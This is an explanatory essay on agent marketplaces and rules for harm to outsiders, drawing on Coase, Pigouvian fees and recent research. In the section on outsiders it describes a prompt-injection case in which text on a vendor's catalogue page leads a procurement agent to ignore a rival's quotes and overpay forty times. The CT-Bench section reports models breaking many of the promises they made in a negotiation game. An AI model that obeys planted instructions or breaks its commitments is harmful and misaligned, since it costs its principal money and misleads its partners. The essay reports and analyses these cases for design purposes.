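# Designing Marketplaces for AI Agents That Account for Harm to Outsiders

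## What is a spillover in a marketplace of AI agents, and who bears it?

An agent marketplace is a platform or protocol on which AI agents find counterparties, agree terms and pay on behalf of people or firms, called their principals. Most of the newer systems use LLM agents, in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, makes the decisions. Many older automated traders, such as those on stock exchanges, follow rules that programmers wrote in advance. A deal between two agents can harm or benefit people who had no part in it. Whoever runs the marketplace can write rules that take those people into account, such as charges, auction formats, disclosure duties, and limits on who may trade and how much. The right rule depends on who bears the effect and how it reaches them.

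### From search to payment

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents make a deal in a simulated market that a mostly Microsoft team built for research. The customer's agent searches a catalogue and gets back a list of businesses' agents. The two sides then exchange text messages about, for example, whether a restaurant has outdoor seating or what its flautas plate costs. The business's agent sends an order proposal with items, quantities and prices, and the customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that cites the proposal. At the start, the customer's agent does not know which businesses can fill the request or what they charge, and the business's agent does not know the customer's budget, so the agents learn most of what they need by asking.

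AI agents can trade real goods. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a classified-ads market among employees in its San Francisco office for one week in December 2025. Claude interviewed people about what they wanted to sell and buy, Anthropic gave each person's agent $100 to spend, and the agents posted listings and haggled. They struck 186 deals, and the employees then brought in the goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, and exchanged them in person.

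In ordinary online shopping, a person still approves the payment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for a limited group of US subscribers on 13 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, which the agent uses to pay, and the charge goes to the real card. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that OpenAI plans to let users delegate routine purchases under standing rules on spending, product category and time period, but left those rules out of the first release. The market is small so far. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites an eMarketer forecast that agents will handle $1.44 billion of US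 online retail sales from end to end in 2026. It also reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200.

These checks protect the principal. A spending cap or a fingerprint scan stops an agent from wasting its user's money. The approval screen lists the merchant, the items, the total and the card, but not how the purchase affects anyone else.

### Who counts as an outsider

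A spillover, which economists call an externality, is an effect of a transaction on someone who did not agree to it and whose gain or loss the parties do not take into account. For example, the noise of a delivery is no longer a spillover if the buyer's agent pays the neighbours for it and they accept, even though they still hear it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a procurement agent at a mid-sized manufacturer that may reorder consumables worth up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page contains text that instructs any reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and buys from that vendor forty times before the monthly review, at 20 per cent above the market price. A clerk who misread the same page would probably have placed one bad order. The agent's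 orders affect the vendor's sales, the rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, if the consumable matters for safety, the risk to workers.

Only the rival and the workers are outsiders, because the deal affects them but they are not parties to it. The manufacturer gave the agent its authority and the vendor took the order, so their gains and losses fall inside the deal, however badly the manufacturer came out of it. The book is therefore too broad in listing all four effects as effects on outsiders, on the ground that nobody affected took part in the delegation that authorised the order.

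The rival and the workers are in very different positions, though. The rival is outside the deal but still in the market, so it can cut its price, improve its listing or send its own agent after the next order. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of trading games with AI help, points out that each completed trade changes what the two traders hold, and so widens or narrows the set of trades open to a third player who sat that one out. That player is in the same position as the rival. The workers are outside the market altogether. They neither buy nor sell there, may not know that the platform exists, and have no bid or order to withdraw. A marketplace operator has no account, address or transaction record for them.

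A customer who shops without an agent falls between the rival and the workers. She rents from the same companies and sees the same price list as everyone else, but she does her own searching and forgets to untick the boxes that other people's software unticks for them. An operator can see her purchases but may not be able to tell that she made them without an agent.

### How the effect travels

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They also expect congestion and price obfuscation (sellers making the true price hard to see), and they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. The costs can fall on outsiders in several ways. Most of the cases below are constructed, so they show how this can happen but not how often it does.

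Congestion is the simplest spillover. Checking a price takes an agent almost no effort, so a badly configured one may check far too often. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's application programming interface (API), the entry point through which programs query a service. The paper uses the case to show that the provider can see the traffic but cannot link it to an account, and it discusses only the provider. But where customers share the same servers, a flood of queries from one will normally slow responses for the rest. Those other customers are outside the deal, whether or not they trade on the marketplace, and no one has asked for their consent.

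A shared database can deteriorate in much the same way. Many LLM agents look up passages in a common store before they answer or act, and the software picks the passages that most closely resemble the question. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) explains that if one agent adds thousands of near-copies of existing entries, retrieval becomes less accurate for every other agent that uses the store, and each query takes more computation. The agent that wrote the copies bears hardly any of this harm. Tomašev and colleagues add that duplication is sometimes harmless or even useful, so the volume of text alone does not measure the damage.

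The workers in the procurement example face a physical risk. They are more likely to get hurt if the favoured vendor's gloves or machine guards are worse than the rival's. The danger comes from the goods and would be the same if the agents had agreed on a different price.

The remaining channel is prices, as car rental illustrates. Suppose a rented day costs the company $80. It advertises a rate of $70 and recovers the other $10 through an add-on that costs it nothing to provide and that customers can cancel but never do. If half the customers then get assistants that cancel the add-on, the company collects an average of $5 per customer from it instead of $10, and must raise the advertised rate to $75 to break even. Customers with assistants now pay $75 instead of $80, while those without pay $85. The unassisted customers pay more because other people stopped paying a charge that had kept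 the advertised rate low. Huang and Xiao (2026) take this prediction from economic theory in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, but they did not detect the burden on unassisted customers in their simulated rental market.

### Why a price change is a separate case

Slow servers, a polluted database and a higher chance of injury are direct effects, which change what a person can do, or what happens to her, at any given price. The $5 on the rental bill is a price-mediated spillover (in economics, a pecuniary externality), which affects others only by changing prices. This distinction determines whether the usual argument for a corrective fee applies.

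Suppose a town has 1,000 hotel rooms, all let at $100 a night in a competitive market. Agents make the town easier to find, fifty new guests arrive, and the price rises to $104. Of the old guests, 950 stay and pay $4 more each, so they lose $3,800 and the hotels gain it. The other fifty drop out, so each must have valued a room at between $100 and $104 and loses at most $4. The fifty newcomers who take their rooms value them at $104 or more. The same rooms are now occupied by people who value them at least as much as the old guests did, so the price rise has moved money from guests to hotels without any overall loss.

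An operator would have to collect $76 a booking to charge the newcomers for the old guests' $3,800 loss. At that rate, a visitor who valued the room at $120 would stay away, and the room would go back to somebody who valued it at $101. The fee would destroy value to correct a loss that the town as a whole did not suffer. A direct effect is different because nobody gains the minutes that users lose to a slow server.

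The result holds only in a competitive market with no other defect, and agent marketplaces will often fall short of that. In the rental example, a day's rental costs the company $80, but customers pay $85 without an assistant and $75 with one. A customer who has no assistant and values the day at $83 will not rent, even though she would pay more than the company's cost. A customer who has an assistant and values the day at $77 will rent, and the company spends $80 to serve him. Each decision wastes $3. The defect here is the hidden charge, and replacing it with one advertised price that includes everything would do more good than a fee on using an assistant.

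The result also fails when traders have market power or when there are very few of them. In a three-player trading game, there is no market price to guide trades, so a trade between two players can leave the third with nothing worth exchanging, even when a different sequence of trades would have been better for all three. Effects that work through prices are therefore worth examining wherever sellers hide charges or face little competition, but they can't be added to the total harm just because someone's bill went up.

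### The welfare sum

For a single deal, let *v* be what the purchase is worth to the buyer, *p* the price, *c* the seller's cost and *h* the direct harm to everyone else in money terms. Total welfare changes by the buyer's gain plus the seller's gain minus the harm to others:

(*v* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*) − *h* = *v* − *c* − *h*

The price cancels out of the total because it affects only how buyer and seller divide the gain, not whether the deal is worth making. If outsiders benefit on balance, *h* is negative and the total exceeds what the parties earn. Darapaneni and colleagues concede that their analysis treats effects on outsiders only as harm, and that a complete account would subtract the benefits from the harm.

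In the factory case, suppose a batch of cheap machine guards is worth $100 to the manufacturer and costs the vendor $70 to supply. If their agents agree on $85, each side gains $15 and has good reason to be pleased with its agent. But if the guards add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that would cost a worker $40,000, the expected harm is $40, and the deal produces a net loss of $10. Harder bargaining by either agent doesn't help the workers, because the price only determines how the manufacturer and vendor divide their $30 gain. At $75, the manufacturer would gain $25 and the vendor $5, but the net loss would still be $10.

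In general, both parties can profit whenever *v* exceeds *c*, but the deal lowers total welfare whenever *h* exceeds *v* − *c*. The agents' messages to each other about items, quantities and prices do not include *h*.

Research on agent marketplaces often measures less than this sum. Bansal and colleagues score their simulated market mainly by consumer welfare, which is the value of each customer's fully satisfied request minus the price paid, summed over all completed transactions. They set the value at twice the average price of the items, so a customer who pays the average price of $12 for dinner adds 12 to the score. The score leaves out the $12 the restaurant receives. If the customer's agent negotiates the price down to $10, the score rises by 2 although the total is unchanged. This is a sensible way to grade a shopping assistant, but it cannot show whether a market is good for everyone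 it affects, and harm to an outsider would not change the score.

### Making the total large, or leaving outsiders no worse off

An operator who cares about spillovers could aim for efficiency, which means making the total benefit as large as possible, or for protection, which means leaving non-participants no worse off. A rule that achieves one often won't achieve the other, though people tend to talk as if it will.

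If the risk were half as large, the expected harm to workers would be $20. The manufacturer and the vendor would still gain $30 together, so the deal would add $10 to the total. The operator has at least four options.

| What the operator does | Buyer and seller | Operator | Workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$30 | $0 | −$20 | +$10 |
| Charges $20 and keeps it | +$10 | +$20 | −$20 | +$10 |
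| Charges $20 and pays it to the workers | +$10 | $0 | $0 | +$10 |
| Forbids the deal | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Judged only by the total, doing nothing and charging the fee are equally good no matter who gets the money, but who gets it matters a great deal to the workers. A ban protects them fully but reduces the total by $10. When the harm was $40, maximizing the total and protecting the workers both meant stopping the deal, and the parties could not have paid for the damage out of their $30. The two aims differ when a deal is worth making but still hurts someone. In those cases, a fee can lead to the best total even if the people harmed receive none of the money.

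Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a regime passes the standard test of efficiency if it enriches platforms and leaves the people who supply the data no poorer, however lopsided the result. They propose scoring a regime by a weighted sum of its efficiency, the position of its worst-off members and what people are able to do under it. They argue that most evaluations already use such weights implicitly, with all the weight on efficiency. The proposal does not specify the weights, but it requires whoever designs the rules to choose them openly.

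A rule that protects outsiders from being made worse off has to specify a baseline and which losses count. The hotel guests who pay $4 more are worse off, and so is a vendor who loses an order to a better quote. A marketplace that shielded everyone from such losses would have to forbid competition. Direct harm has the stronger claim to protection, since no one else gains what the injured worker loses. The case for shielding customers without assistants from repricing is more contestable, and depends largely on whether they could get an assistant if they wanted one. The natural baseline for those customers is the same market before other customers had assistants, while for the workers it is the same shift without the order.

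## Could agents bargain the harm away without special rules?

If the factory workers had their own agents, those agents could join the talks over the machine guards. They could demand payment for the extra risk or offer the manufacturer money to buy safer guards. If such talks worked, the operator would need neither a fee nor a ban. The economist Ronald Coase worked out when such private deals can succeed, and some writers think AI agents could now make them practical.

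### Coase's argument

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he keeps the steer only if it earns enough to cover the $3 and his other costs. If the law doesn't make him pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it. Keeping the steer then means giving up that $3, so it costs him the same as paying for the damage. The herd is the same size under either law, and only the payments differ.

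Bargaining can also lead to a cheaper remedy than compensation. In another of Coase's cases, a liable cattle-raiser pays $3 a year for crop damage on land that earns the farmer only $2. Both do better if the cattle-raiser instead pays the farmer, say, $2.50 to leave the land unplanted.

The argument has three premises. First, the law has to settle who holds the right, so that both sides know who must pay whom. Second, transaction costs have to be low. Coase includes in these the costs of finding the other people, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Third, both sides have to know what is at stake, as the farmer and the cattle-raiser do. Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. He thought government regulation was especially likely to improve matters when many people are involved, as with smoke.

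### What agents are supposed to change

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that agents could remove most of the transaction costs of bargaining. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that a delivery truck wants to use. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for entry, and the truck's agent works out whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take another route. Residents name the price themselves, whereas a regulator would have to estimate the harm to set a Pigouvian fee. Krier also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents agreeing almost instantly on what a factory must pay to increase its emissions.

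He concedes that agents cannot decide who initially holds the right, that courts must enforce the deals, and that poorer people may need publicly funded agents. He also accepts that the state should prohibit some dangers, such as an engineered pathogen, because nobody can sensibly put a price on them. His cases are thought experiments, so they illustrate the proposal without testing it.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi and colleagues build on an earlier article in which Coase used transaction costs to explain why firms exist. They expect agents to cut those costs sharply, but they don't claim that this will keep outsiders safe. They warn that people can each have good reason to adopt an agent and still produce a poor result together. For example, when tailoring a job application with AI takes almost no effort, employers receive too many applications to read. Lower transaction costs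 make it easier to bargain over harm, but also easier to do things that cause it.

### One truck and one hundred households

Suppose a delivery agent finds a route through a residential street that earns its owner $60 more than the next-best route. The truck's noise and fumes do $1 of harm to each of 100 households, and everyone knows these figures. The total harm of $100 exceeds the $60 gain, so the truck should stay off the street.

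If the households hold the right to keep the truck out and each has an agent, the owner would have to offer them at least $100 in total. The route is worth less than that to her, so she keeps the truck away and nobody pays anything.

If the owner holds the right to drive, the households can pay her not to. At 80 cents each, she receives $80 instead of earning $60, and each household avoids a $1 loss. The truck stays away again, which is efficient, but the bargain does not protect the households, who are $80 poorer than they would be if the right were theirs. The joint gain is only $40, so the bargain is worth arranging only if that costs less than 40 cents a household. Krier's case is most convincing here because messages between agents could cost much less than that, while letters and phone calls would probably cost more.

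But a household can refuse to pay and still enjoy the quiet street if enough others pay. The others can raise their contributions, but no household will give more than $1. Once 41 households refuse, the remaining 59 cannot match the owner's $60, and the truck drives through.

The agents could try to prevent this with a contract that takes effect only if all 100 households sign. But if one refuses, the other 99 can still raise $79.20 at 80 cents each and would gain by making a new deal without it. A household that foresees this has a reason to refuse. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) finds that, in a model where everyone has full information and can sign binding agreements, people cooperate fully on a shared benefit only in some cases. Better communication between agents would not remove this problem.

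Hold-outs can block a deal when the households have the right and the route is worth more than the harm. Suppose the route earns $150. The owner could pay each household $1.20 and keep $30, but she needs everyone's consent. If two households demand $30 each and the other 98 accept $1, she would have to pay $158, which is more than the route earns. The truck stays away, and a net gain of $50 is lost.

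Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. Each household privately enters the least it would accept, and software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. He argues that nobody then gains by exaggerating, but that depends on how the software sets the payment. If the payment has to satisfy the most demanding household, a household that enters $1.40 instead of $1 raises everyone's payment to $1.40, and the owner still accepts because the total of $140 is less than $150. If the owner instead makes a fixed offer of $1.40 each, nobody has a reason to lie, but a family with an asthmatic child may need $5 and refuse, blocking a route worth $46 more than the total harm.

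He would also charge people who keep naming extreme prices, and make a group that vetoes a project compensate those who lose from the veto. These measures might well work, but they would have to bind hold-outs without their agreement, which makes them special rules of the kind that bargaining was supposed to replace.

A deal with one group can also hurt another. If Elm Street's residents pay the truck to stay away and it moves to Oak Street, the residents there are worse off because of a contract they never signed. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* shows that when one party makes separate public contracts with many others, the result is inefficient if those contracts change how well people do when they refuse. Bargaining is harder still when everyone harms everyone else. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms whose automation reduces demand for one another's products, and concludes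 that stopping this would require an agreement among all of them, which they could not sustain.

### When people know only their own side

In practice, only the household knows how much the fumes bother it, and only the owner knows what the route earns. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when valuations are private in this way, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal, even between two people, if both are free to walk away and nobody outside adds money. The proof assumes that the two valuations are independent and can fall anywhere within overlapping ranges, so either side might value the right more. The household gains by overstating its harm and the owner by understating her profit, so they sometimes miss a deal that would have helped both.

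Suppose a single household's harm and the owner's gain are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Even the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the gain exceeds the harm by at least $25. About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16 per cent of the possible net gain.

An outside subsidy could rescue these deals, and auctions designed to reward honesty also need outside money. Faster agents and cheaper computing would not help, because neither reduces people's incentive to exaggerate. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats private information as a fundamental transaction cost in its own right. A loyal agent would exaggerate on its principal's behalf. Verified evidence could help, but an air sensor can't measure how much the family minds the fumes it detects.

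Bargaining usually becomes less effective as more people are involved. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows that when a decision needs everyone's agreement and people's valuations are private and independent, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. But neighbours who breathe the same fumes may have correlated valuations. *Pollution claim settlements under correlated information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) finds that free-riding is less of a problem in large groups when harms are correlated, and that an efficient result is then possible if payments balance on average rather than in every case. Bargaining is therefore more promising for a shared nuisance than for one that affects each household differently.

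Agents may also have to learn the effects of their actions as they go. According to the survey *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), learning agents may be unable to reach the best outcome without property rights, but suitable payments can restore a version of Coase's result. Bargaining may therefore still work when agents do not know the effects in advance, provided that property rights are settled.

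### People with no agent, and rights nobody has settled

Suppose only 50 of the 100 households have agents, and the route earns $60 as before. If the owner has the right to drive, those 50 can offer her at most $50, which is less than the route earns, so she drives. If the households have the right but the protocol asks only those with agents, the owner can pay them $1 each, drive, and keep $10. The other 50 households lose a total of $50 and receive nothing.

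Krier would fund basic agents publicly, much as states fund public defenders. He would give generous support to matters such as healthcare and democratic decisions, but not to disputes over garage parking. Diesel fumes could belong in either category. He also suggests giving everyone some computing credit to spend as they like, which would avoid having to decide which disputes deserve support.

Vouchers can't help people who don't exist yet. If the truck leaves pollutants in the soil of a playground, the children who will play there in twenty years have no preferences yet for an agent to learn. A trustee could bargain for them, but someone would have to appoint one and decide whether it may sell their rights. Krier doesn't discuss future people.

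For the people alive now, he would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. He accepts that the starting point can affect the outcome as well as who gets paid. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, and people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Courts have dealt with noise and smoke for centuries, but it is much less clear who is entitled to a shared database free of near-copies, and agents can't trade that right until somebody defines it.

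Giving the right to the owner also invites threats, because anyone who might drive down the street can ask for money not to. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd to extract a bigger payment, but thought such tactics would not change the final outcome. But steers cost money, whereas an agent can draft a thousand routes for almost nothing, so the households would need some way to tell which trucks were really coming.

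### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Agents also have to keep their bargains. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do with a game called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same language model cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One has red chips and the other has blue, so on many boards at least one needs help. In the main version, a player can promise to use its own chips for its partner's later steps and then fail to do so.

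Six models from 2025 broke 32 per cent of these promises on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 per cent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 per cent. The pairs earned 77 per cent of the highest possible joint score. Wyse and colleagues then let the models negotiate a contract before play. When the game converted the terms into a structured record and enforced them automatically, the joint score rose to 89 per cent.

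On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with an automatically enforced one, and 46 per cent with one left in ordinary language. The models seemed to rely too heavily on the ordinary-language contract and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average reward rose by 68 per cent under the automatic contracts, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player may have failed to spot ways to use its position. More capable models might find them, so households with little leverage may not gain as much. Most models played each board only once per contract type, always against a copy of themselves. The results support automatic enforcement between two parties, but they cannot show whether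 100 households would reach a deal or what would happen to people outside it.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose even stricter enforcement. The parties write their terms in a formal language, and a program called the Airlock carries out an agent's action only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the action complies with those terms. For example, if a family sets a travel budget of €2,000, the agent cannot make a booking that would exceed it.

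Such a contract could hold the truck's agent to a promise to avoid the street, or just as reliably to a customer's order that sends the truck through it. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement may benefit its parties while harming others, and that credible commitments can strengthen threats. They suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts, but leave open who should decide which agreements to allow.

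### What the protocol would have to provide

The protocol would have to carry offers between buyer and seller and also record who holds the right to the street. It would have to identify the households the route affects and notify them early enough to respond. Each household would need an agent or a shared representative, and the protocol would have to check that each claim came from a different household. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one person can create many false identities, which here would let that person collect the same compensation several times. The compensation could stay in escrow until location data confirmed that the truck had kept to the deal, and a court could settle disputes.

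The protocol would also need a rule for households that refuse or never reply. Treating silence as consent means the truck can drive past people who never saw the notice, while treating it as refusal means a single unread message can block a route that would have left everyone better off.

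## How would a fee on harmful agent actions work?

The operator estimates the harm an action does to others and charges the agent for it. This doesn't require anyone's consent, so the operator can charge the fee even if the people affected have no agents, don't read their messages or don't know the marketplace exists. Economists call this a Pigouvian fee, after Arthur Pigou, who argued for such charges in 1920. It equals the extra harm that one more unit of an activity does to others.

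### Setting the fee

Suppose shopping agents query a shared price service, and every query slows the service for its other users. Let *q* be the number of queries a day, in thousands. Later queries find smaller price differences, so the *q*-th thousand is worth 10 − *q* dollars to the agents' principals. Each thousand costs the principals $1 in computing and other users $3 in delay.

An agent that works only for its principal keeps making queries until the value of another thousand, 10 − *q*, falls to their cost of 1, which happens at nine thousand queries. If the agent also counted the delay, which adds a harm of 3 per thousand queries, it would stop when 10 − *q* = 1 + 3, at six thousand. With a fee of *t* per thousand queries, the agent stops when 10 − *q* = 1 + *t*. A fee of 3 therefore makes it stop at six thousand, even if it doesn't take the delay into account.

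| Fee per thousand | Queries (thousands) | Principals' gain after the fee | Fee revenue | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 9 | $40.50 | $0 | −$27 | $13.50 |
| $3 | 6 | $18 | $18 | −$18 | $18 |
| $6 | 3 | $4.50 | $18 | −$9 | $13.50 |

A fee of $6, twice the harm, is no better than no fee. It halves the harm that would remain under a $3 fee, but it also stops queries worth more than their full cost of $4. Small mistakes matter much less. In this example the loss is half the square of the error in the fee, so a fee of $2 or $4 still brings the total to $17.50.

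*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists three ways a firm can respond to such a fee: do less of the activity, switch to something less harmful, or pass the fee on to its customers. The example includes only the first. A real agent might store yesterday's prices and ask only for changes, which would reduce the delay with less loss to its principal. Passing the fee on can also help if customers then ask for fewer searches.

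A principal who gains enough from a harmful action will pay the fee and continue. That is the intended result when the harm is slow servers, but it would be strange to handle every harm this way. Faivre and Cen think that privacy loss and discrimination may be poorly suited to taxation.

### What happens to the revenue

Even with the right fee, the other users still bear $18 of harm. The fee raises $18, which is enough to compensate them in full, but only if the operator pays it to them.

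An operator that keeps the fee revenue has a reason to set the wrong fee. If it cared only about that revenue, it would charge $4.50 per thousand queries, which brings in $20.25, the most any fee can raise here. It would charge the same amount even if the queries did no harm. Someone who doesn't receive the revenue should therefore set the fee, or at least check it.

If the operator compensates users for each minute of delay, a company with a large nightly job has no reason to move it to a quieter hour. Paying every user the same amount avoids this problem but overpays those who hardly noticed the delay. To compensate people outside the market, such as the factory workers, the operator would need a fund or a public body to distribute the money.

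Faivre and Cen point out that tax revenue may not reach the people harmed unless the law earmarks it. California raised tobacco taxes after a 2016 ballot measure and directed part of the revenue to public programmes, including tobacco prevention in schools. A marketplace could make a similar commitment about its fee revenue in its terms of service.

### Charging for near-copies

Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee to keep agents from cluttering a shared database with near-copies. When an agent submits text, software compares it with the database's verified entries and calculates the fee. The fee is high for text that is 95 per cent redundant and low for new, verifiable information. They give no formula for converting similarity into dollars.

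Software can measure similarity in a fraction of a second, usually by converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The harm is much harder to measure because it depends on how many agents later search for the same subject, how often the copy displaces a better passage, and how much a wrong answer hurts them.

An entry's similarity to others in the store is a poor guide to its value. "The recommended dose is 5 mg" and "The recommended dose is 50 mg" are almost identical, but if the second corrects the first, it may be the most valuable entry there. A made-up product review may resemble nothing else in the store. The requirement that information be verifiable would exclude the review if somebody paid to check it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) describes agents that fill shared memory with information of little relevance. That information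 could also be entirely new. An agent could also pad a copy of an existing entry with unrelated text until the software scored it as original.

The fee would also penalize useful repetition. A second inspector who confirms a safety reading writes nearly the same sentence as the first, and the second report is valuable because it matches. Tomašev and colleagues say that wider use of the fee would need estimators of information value designed for each problem. The fee makes most sense where copies have no use, such as in a catalogue with one entry per product. Even there, if the operator can merge duplicates for a hundredth of a cent each, the fee should be no higher than that, because a copy does no more harm.

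### Charging for messages and tokens

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a very small tax on interactions between agents, modelled on taxes meant to discourage rapid financial trading. Since a message costs almost nothing, an agent can haggle by making huge numbers of offers, query a service constantly, or repeatedly probe another agent for weaknesses. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends 40 messages to book a restaurant would pay 4 cents, while one that sends a million would pay $1,000.

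To charge per message, the operator only has to count messages and know whom to bill. But the harm from each message depends heavily on how busy the server is when it arrives. Suppose a server can handle 100 messages a second on average. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals, one more message adds 0.02 seconds in total to everyone else's waiting when 50 arrive each second. When 90 arrive each second, it adds 0.9 seconds, or 45 times as much.

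He and colleagues make the same objection to flat prices per token, the small unit of text that AI providers use for billing. Two requests with the same number of tokens can cause different delays, depending on their timing and on how much earlier work the server can reuse. Some providers already adjust for this. OpenAI, for example, gives a 50 per cent discount on jobs that can wait up to 24 hours. Tomašev and colleagues would let the market automatically raise transaction costs for unusually fast agents, which is closer to charging for congestion than a flat tax is.

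A flat tax also discourages useful search. An agent that asks thirty shops for a quote pays ten times as much as one that asks three, although the extra requests push the shops to compete. If a job passes through five specialist agents, the principal pays the tax at every handover, but pays none if a single large agent does everything internally. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the tax has risks and downsides but do not specify them.

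A token tax, which *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes as a promising way to penalise wasteful AI use, has a related problem. An agent that double-checks the safety certificate of a machine guard uses more tokens than one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues worry that careful agents could lose business because safety checks take computing power and time, and a token tax would add to that disadvantage.

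### Charging for sending an agent

Agents can do harm just by reading web pages. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) models websites that depend on advertising revenue. An agent that reads a page for its user doesn't respond to the advertisements. Advertisers in the model know what share of visits come from agents but not which ones, so they pay less for every view. "Lemons" refers to the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car pay less for every car.

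Suppose a human view is worth *v* to an advertiser and an agent's view is worth nothing. If agents make a share *a* of all visits, advertisers pay *v*(1 − *a*) per view. A user sends an agent whenever the benefit to her exceeds her own cost, ignoring the effect on publishers. Each visit by an agent instead of a human costs publishers *v* and earns the agent's provider a profit of *m*. The efficient fee is therefore *v* − *m*, as long as *v* is larger than *m*.

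Suppose *v* is 5 cents and *m* is 1 cent. Delegation is worth 8 cents to every user, and users' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 cents. Without a fee, 80 per cent of users delegate and publishers earn 1 cent a visit. With a fee of 4 cents, 40 per cent delegate and publishers earn 3 cents. The total gain rises from 5 cents a visit to 5.8. The fee raises 1.6 cents a visit, less than the 2 cents that publishers still lose compared with having no agents.

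To set this fee, the operator must recognise delegated visits and know both the provider's profit and what a human view of each page would earn. The fee counts every delegated visit as a lost human view, but a publisher loses no advertising income if the user blocks advertisements or would never have opened the page herself. A public library's website that carries no advertisements loses none either. Hasan notes that shopping agents that intend to buy would also change the calculation. The value of *v* is debatable too, because an advertisement that only takes a sale from a competitor is worth less to society than to the advertiser.

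Hasan then considers what a single publisher should do. Suppose a publisher gets a million visits, 40 per cent of them by agents, and earns the blended price of 3 cents a view. If it does nothing, it earns $30,000. If it blocks agents and half of their users return in person, it gets 800,000 visits and earns $24,000, minus the cost of blocking. If it charges agents 1 cent a visit, it earns $34,000, minus the cost of collection. In the model, a well-chosen toll is always better than blocking or doing nothing.

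This result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a toll drives no agents away. That may hold when an agent needs the methodology of one particular paper in *Nature*, but it is unlikely to hold when the agent needs a weather forecast. Hasan concedes that the toll may no longer be best when substitutes are easy to find. The second assumption is that a publisher that blocks agents still can't convince advertisers that its audience is human. If it could, it would earn 5 cents on each of its 800,000 visits, or $40,000, which is more than it earns with the toll. A publisher that can identify agents well enough to bill them should have some evidence to show advertisers.

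By assumption, this toll doesn't change anyone's decision to send an agent, so publishers earn money but the harm isn't reduced. The toll would work as a Pigouvian fee only if the publishers' charges added up to *v* − *m* and the providers passed them on to users.

The model also has a tipping point, because publishers have fixed costs. Suppose a publisher would earn $50,000 from an entirely human audience and spends $20,000 on staff and servers. Without toll income, it closes once agents make more than 60 per cent of its visits. Tolls and higher advertising prices raise that threshold. The market collapses when even the most resilient publisher can't cover its costs. Hasan assumes that no publisher could survive on tolls alone, so the market is certain to collapse if agents make all the visits. The model has not been fitted to data, so it can't be used to estimate how close the market is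 to collapse.

### Charging by volume

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, derive a fee for AI-generated content that makes good work harder to find. The same reasoning could apply to listings and reviews in an agent marketplace. They put the cost to consumers at *b* ln(1 + *hD*), where *D* is the volume of AI content, *h* determines how quickly volume turns into noise, *b* measures how much the noise bothers people, and ln is the natural logarithm. The harm from one more unit is the slope of this curve, so the fee is

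*t* = *bh* / (1 + *hD*)

with *D* set at the efficient volume. If *b* is 2 and *h* is 1, with money in dollars, the fee is $1 per unit when *D* is 1, 50 cents when it is 3 and 20 cents when it is 9. It falls because the logarithm makes each additional item less harmful than the one before. This is plausible for a reader who is already skimming past junk. But if readers eventually give up and leave the platform, the next item could do more harm than the earlier ones, and the formula would charge least when the damage was greatest.

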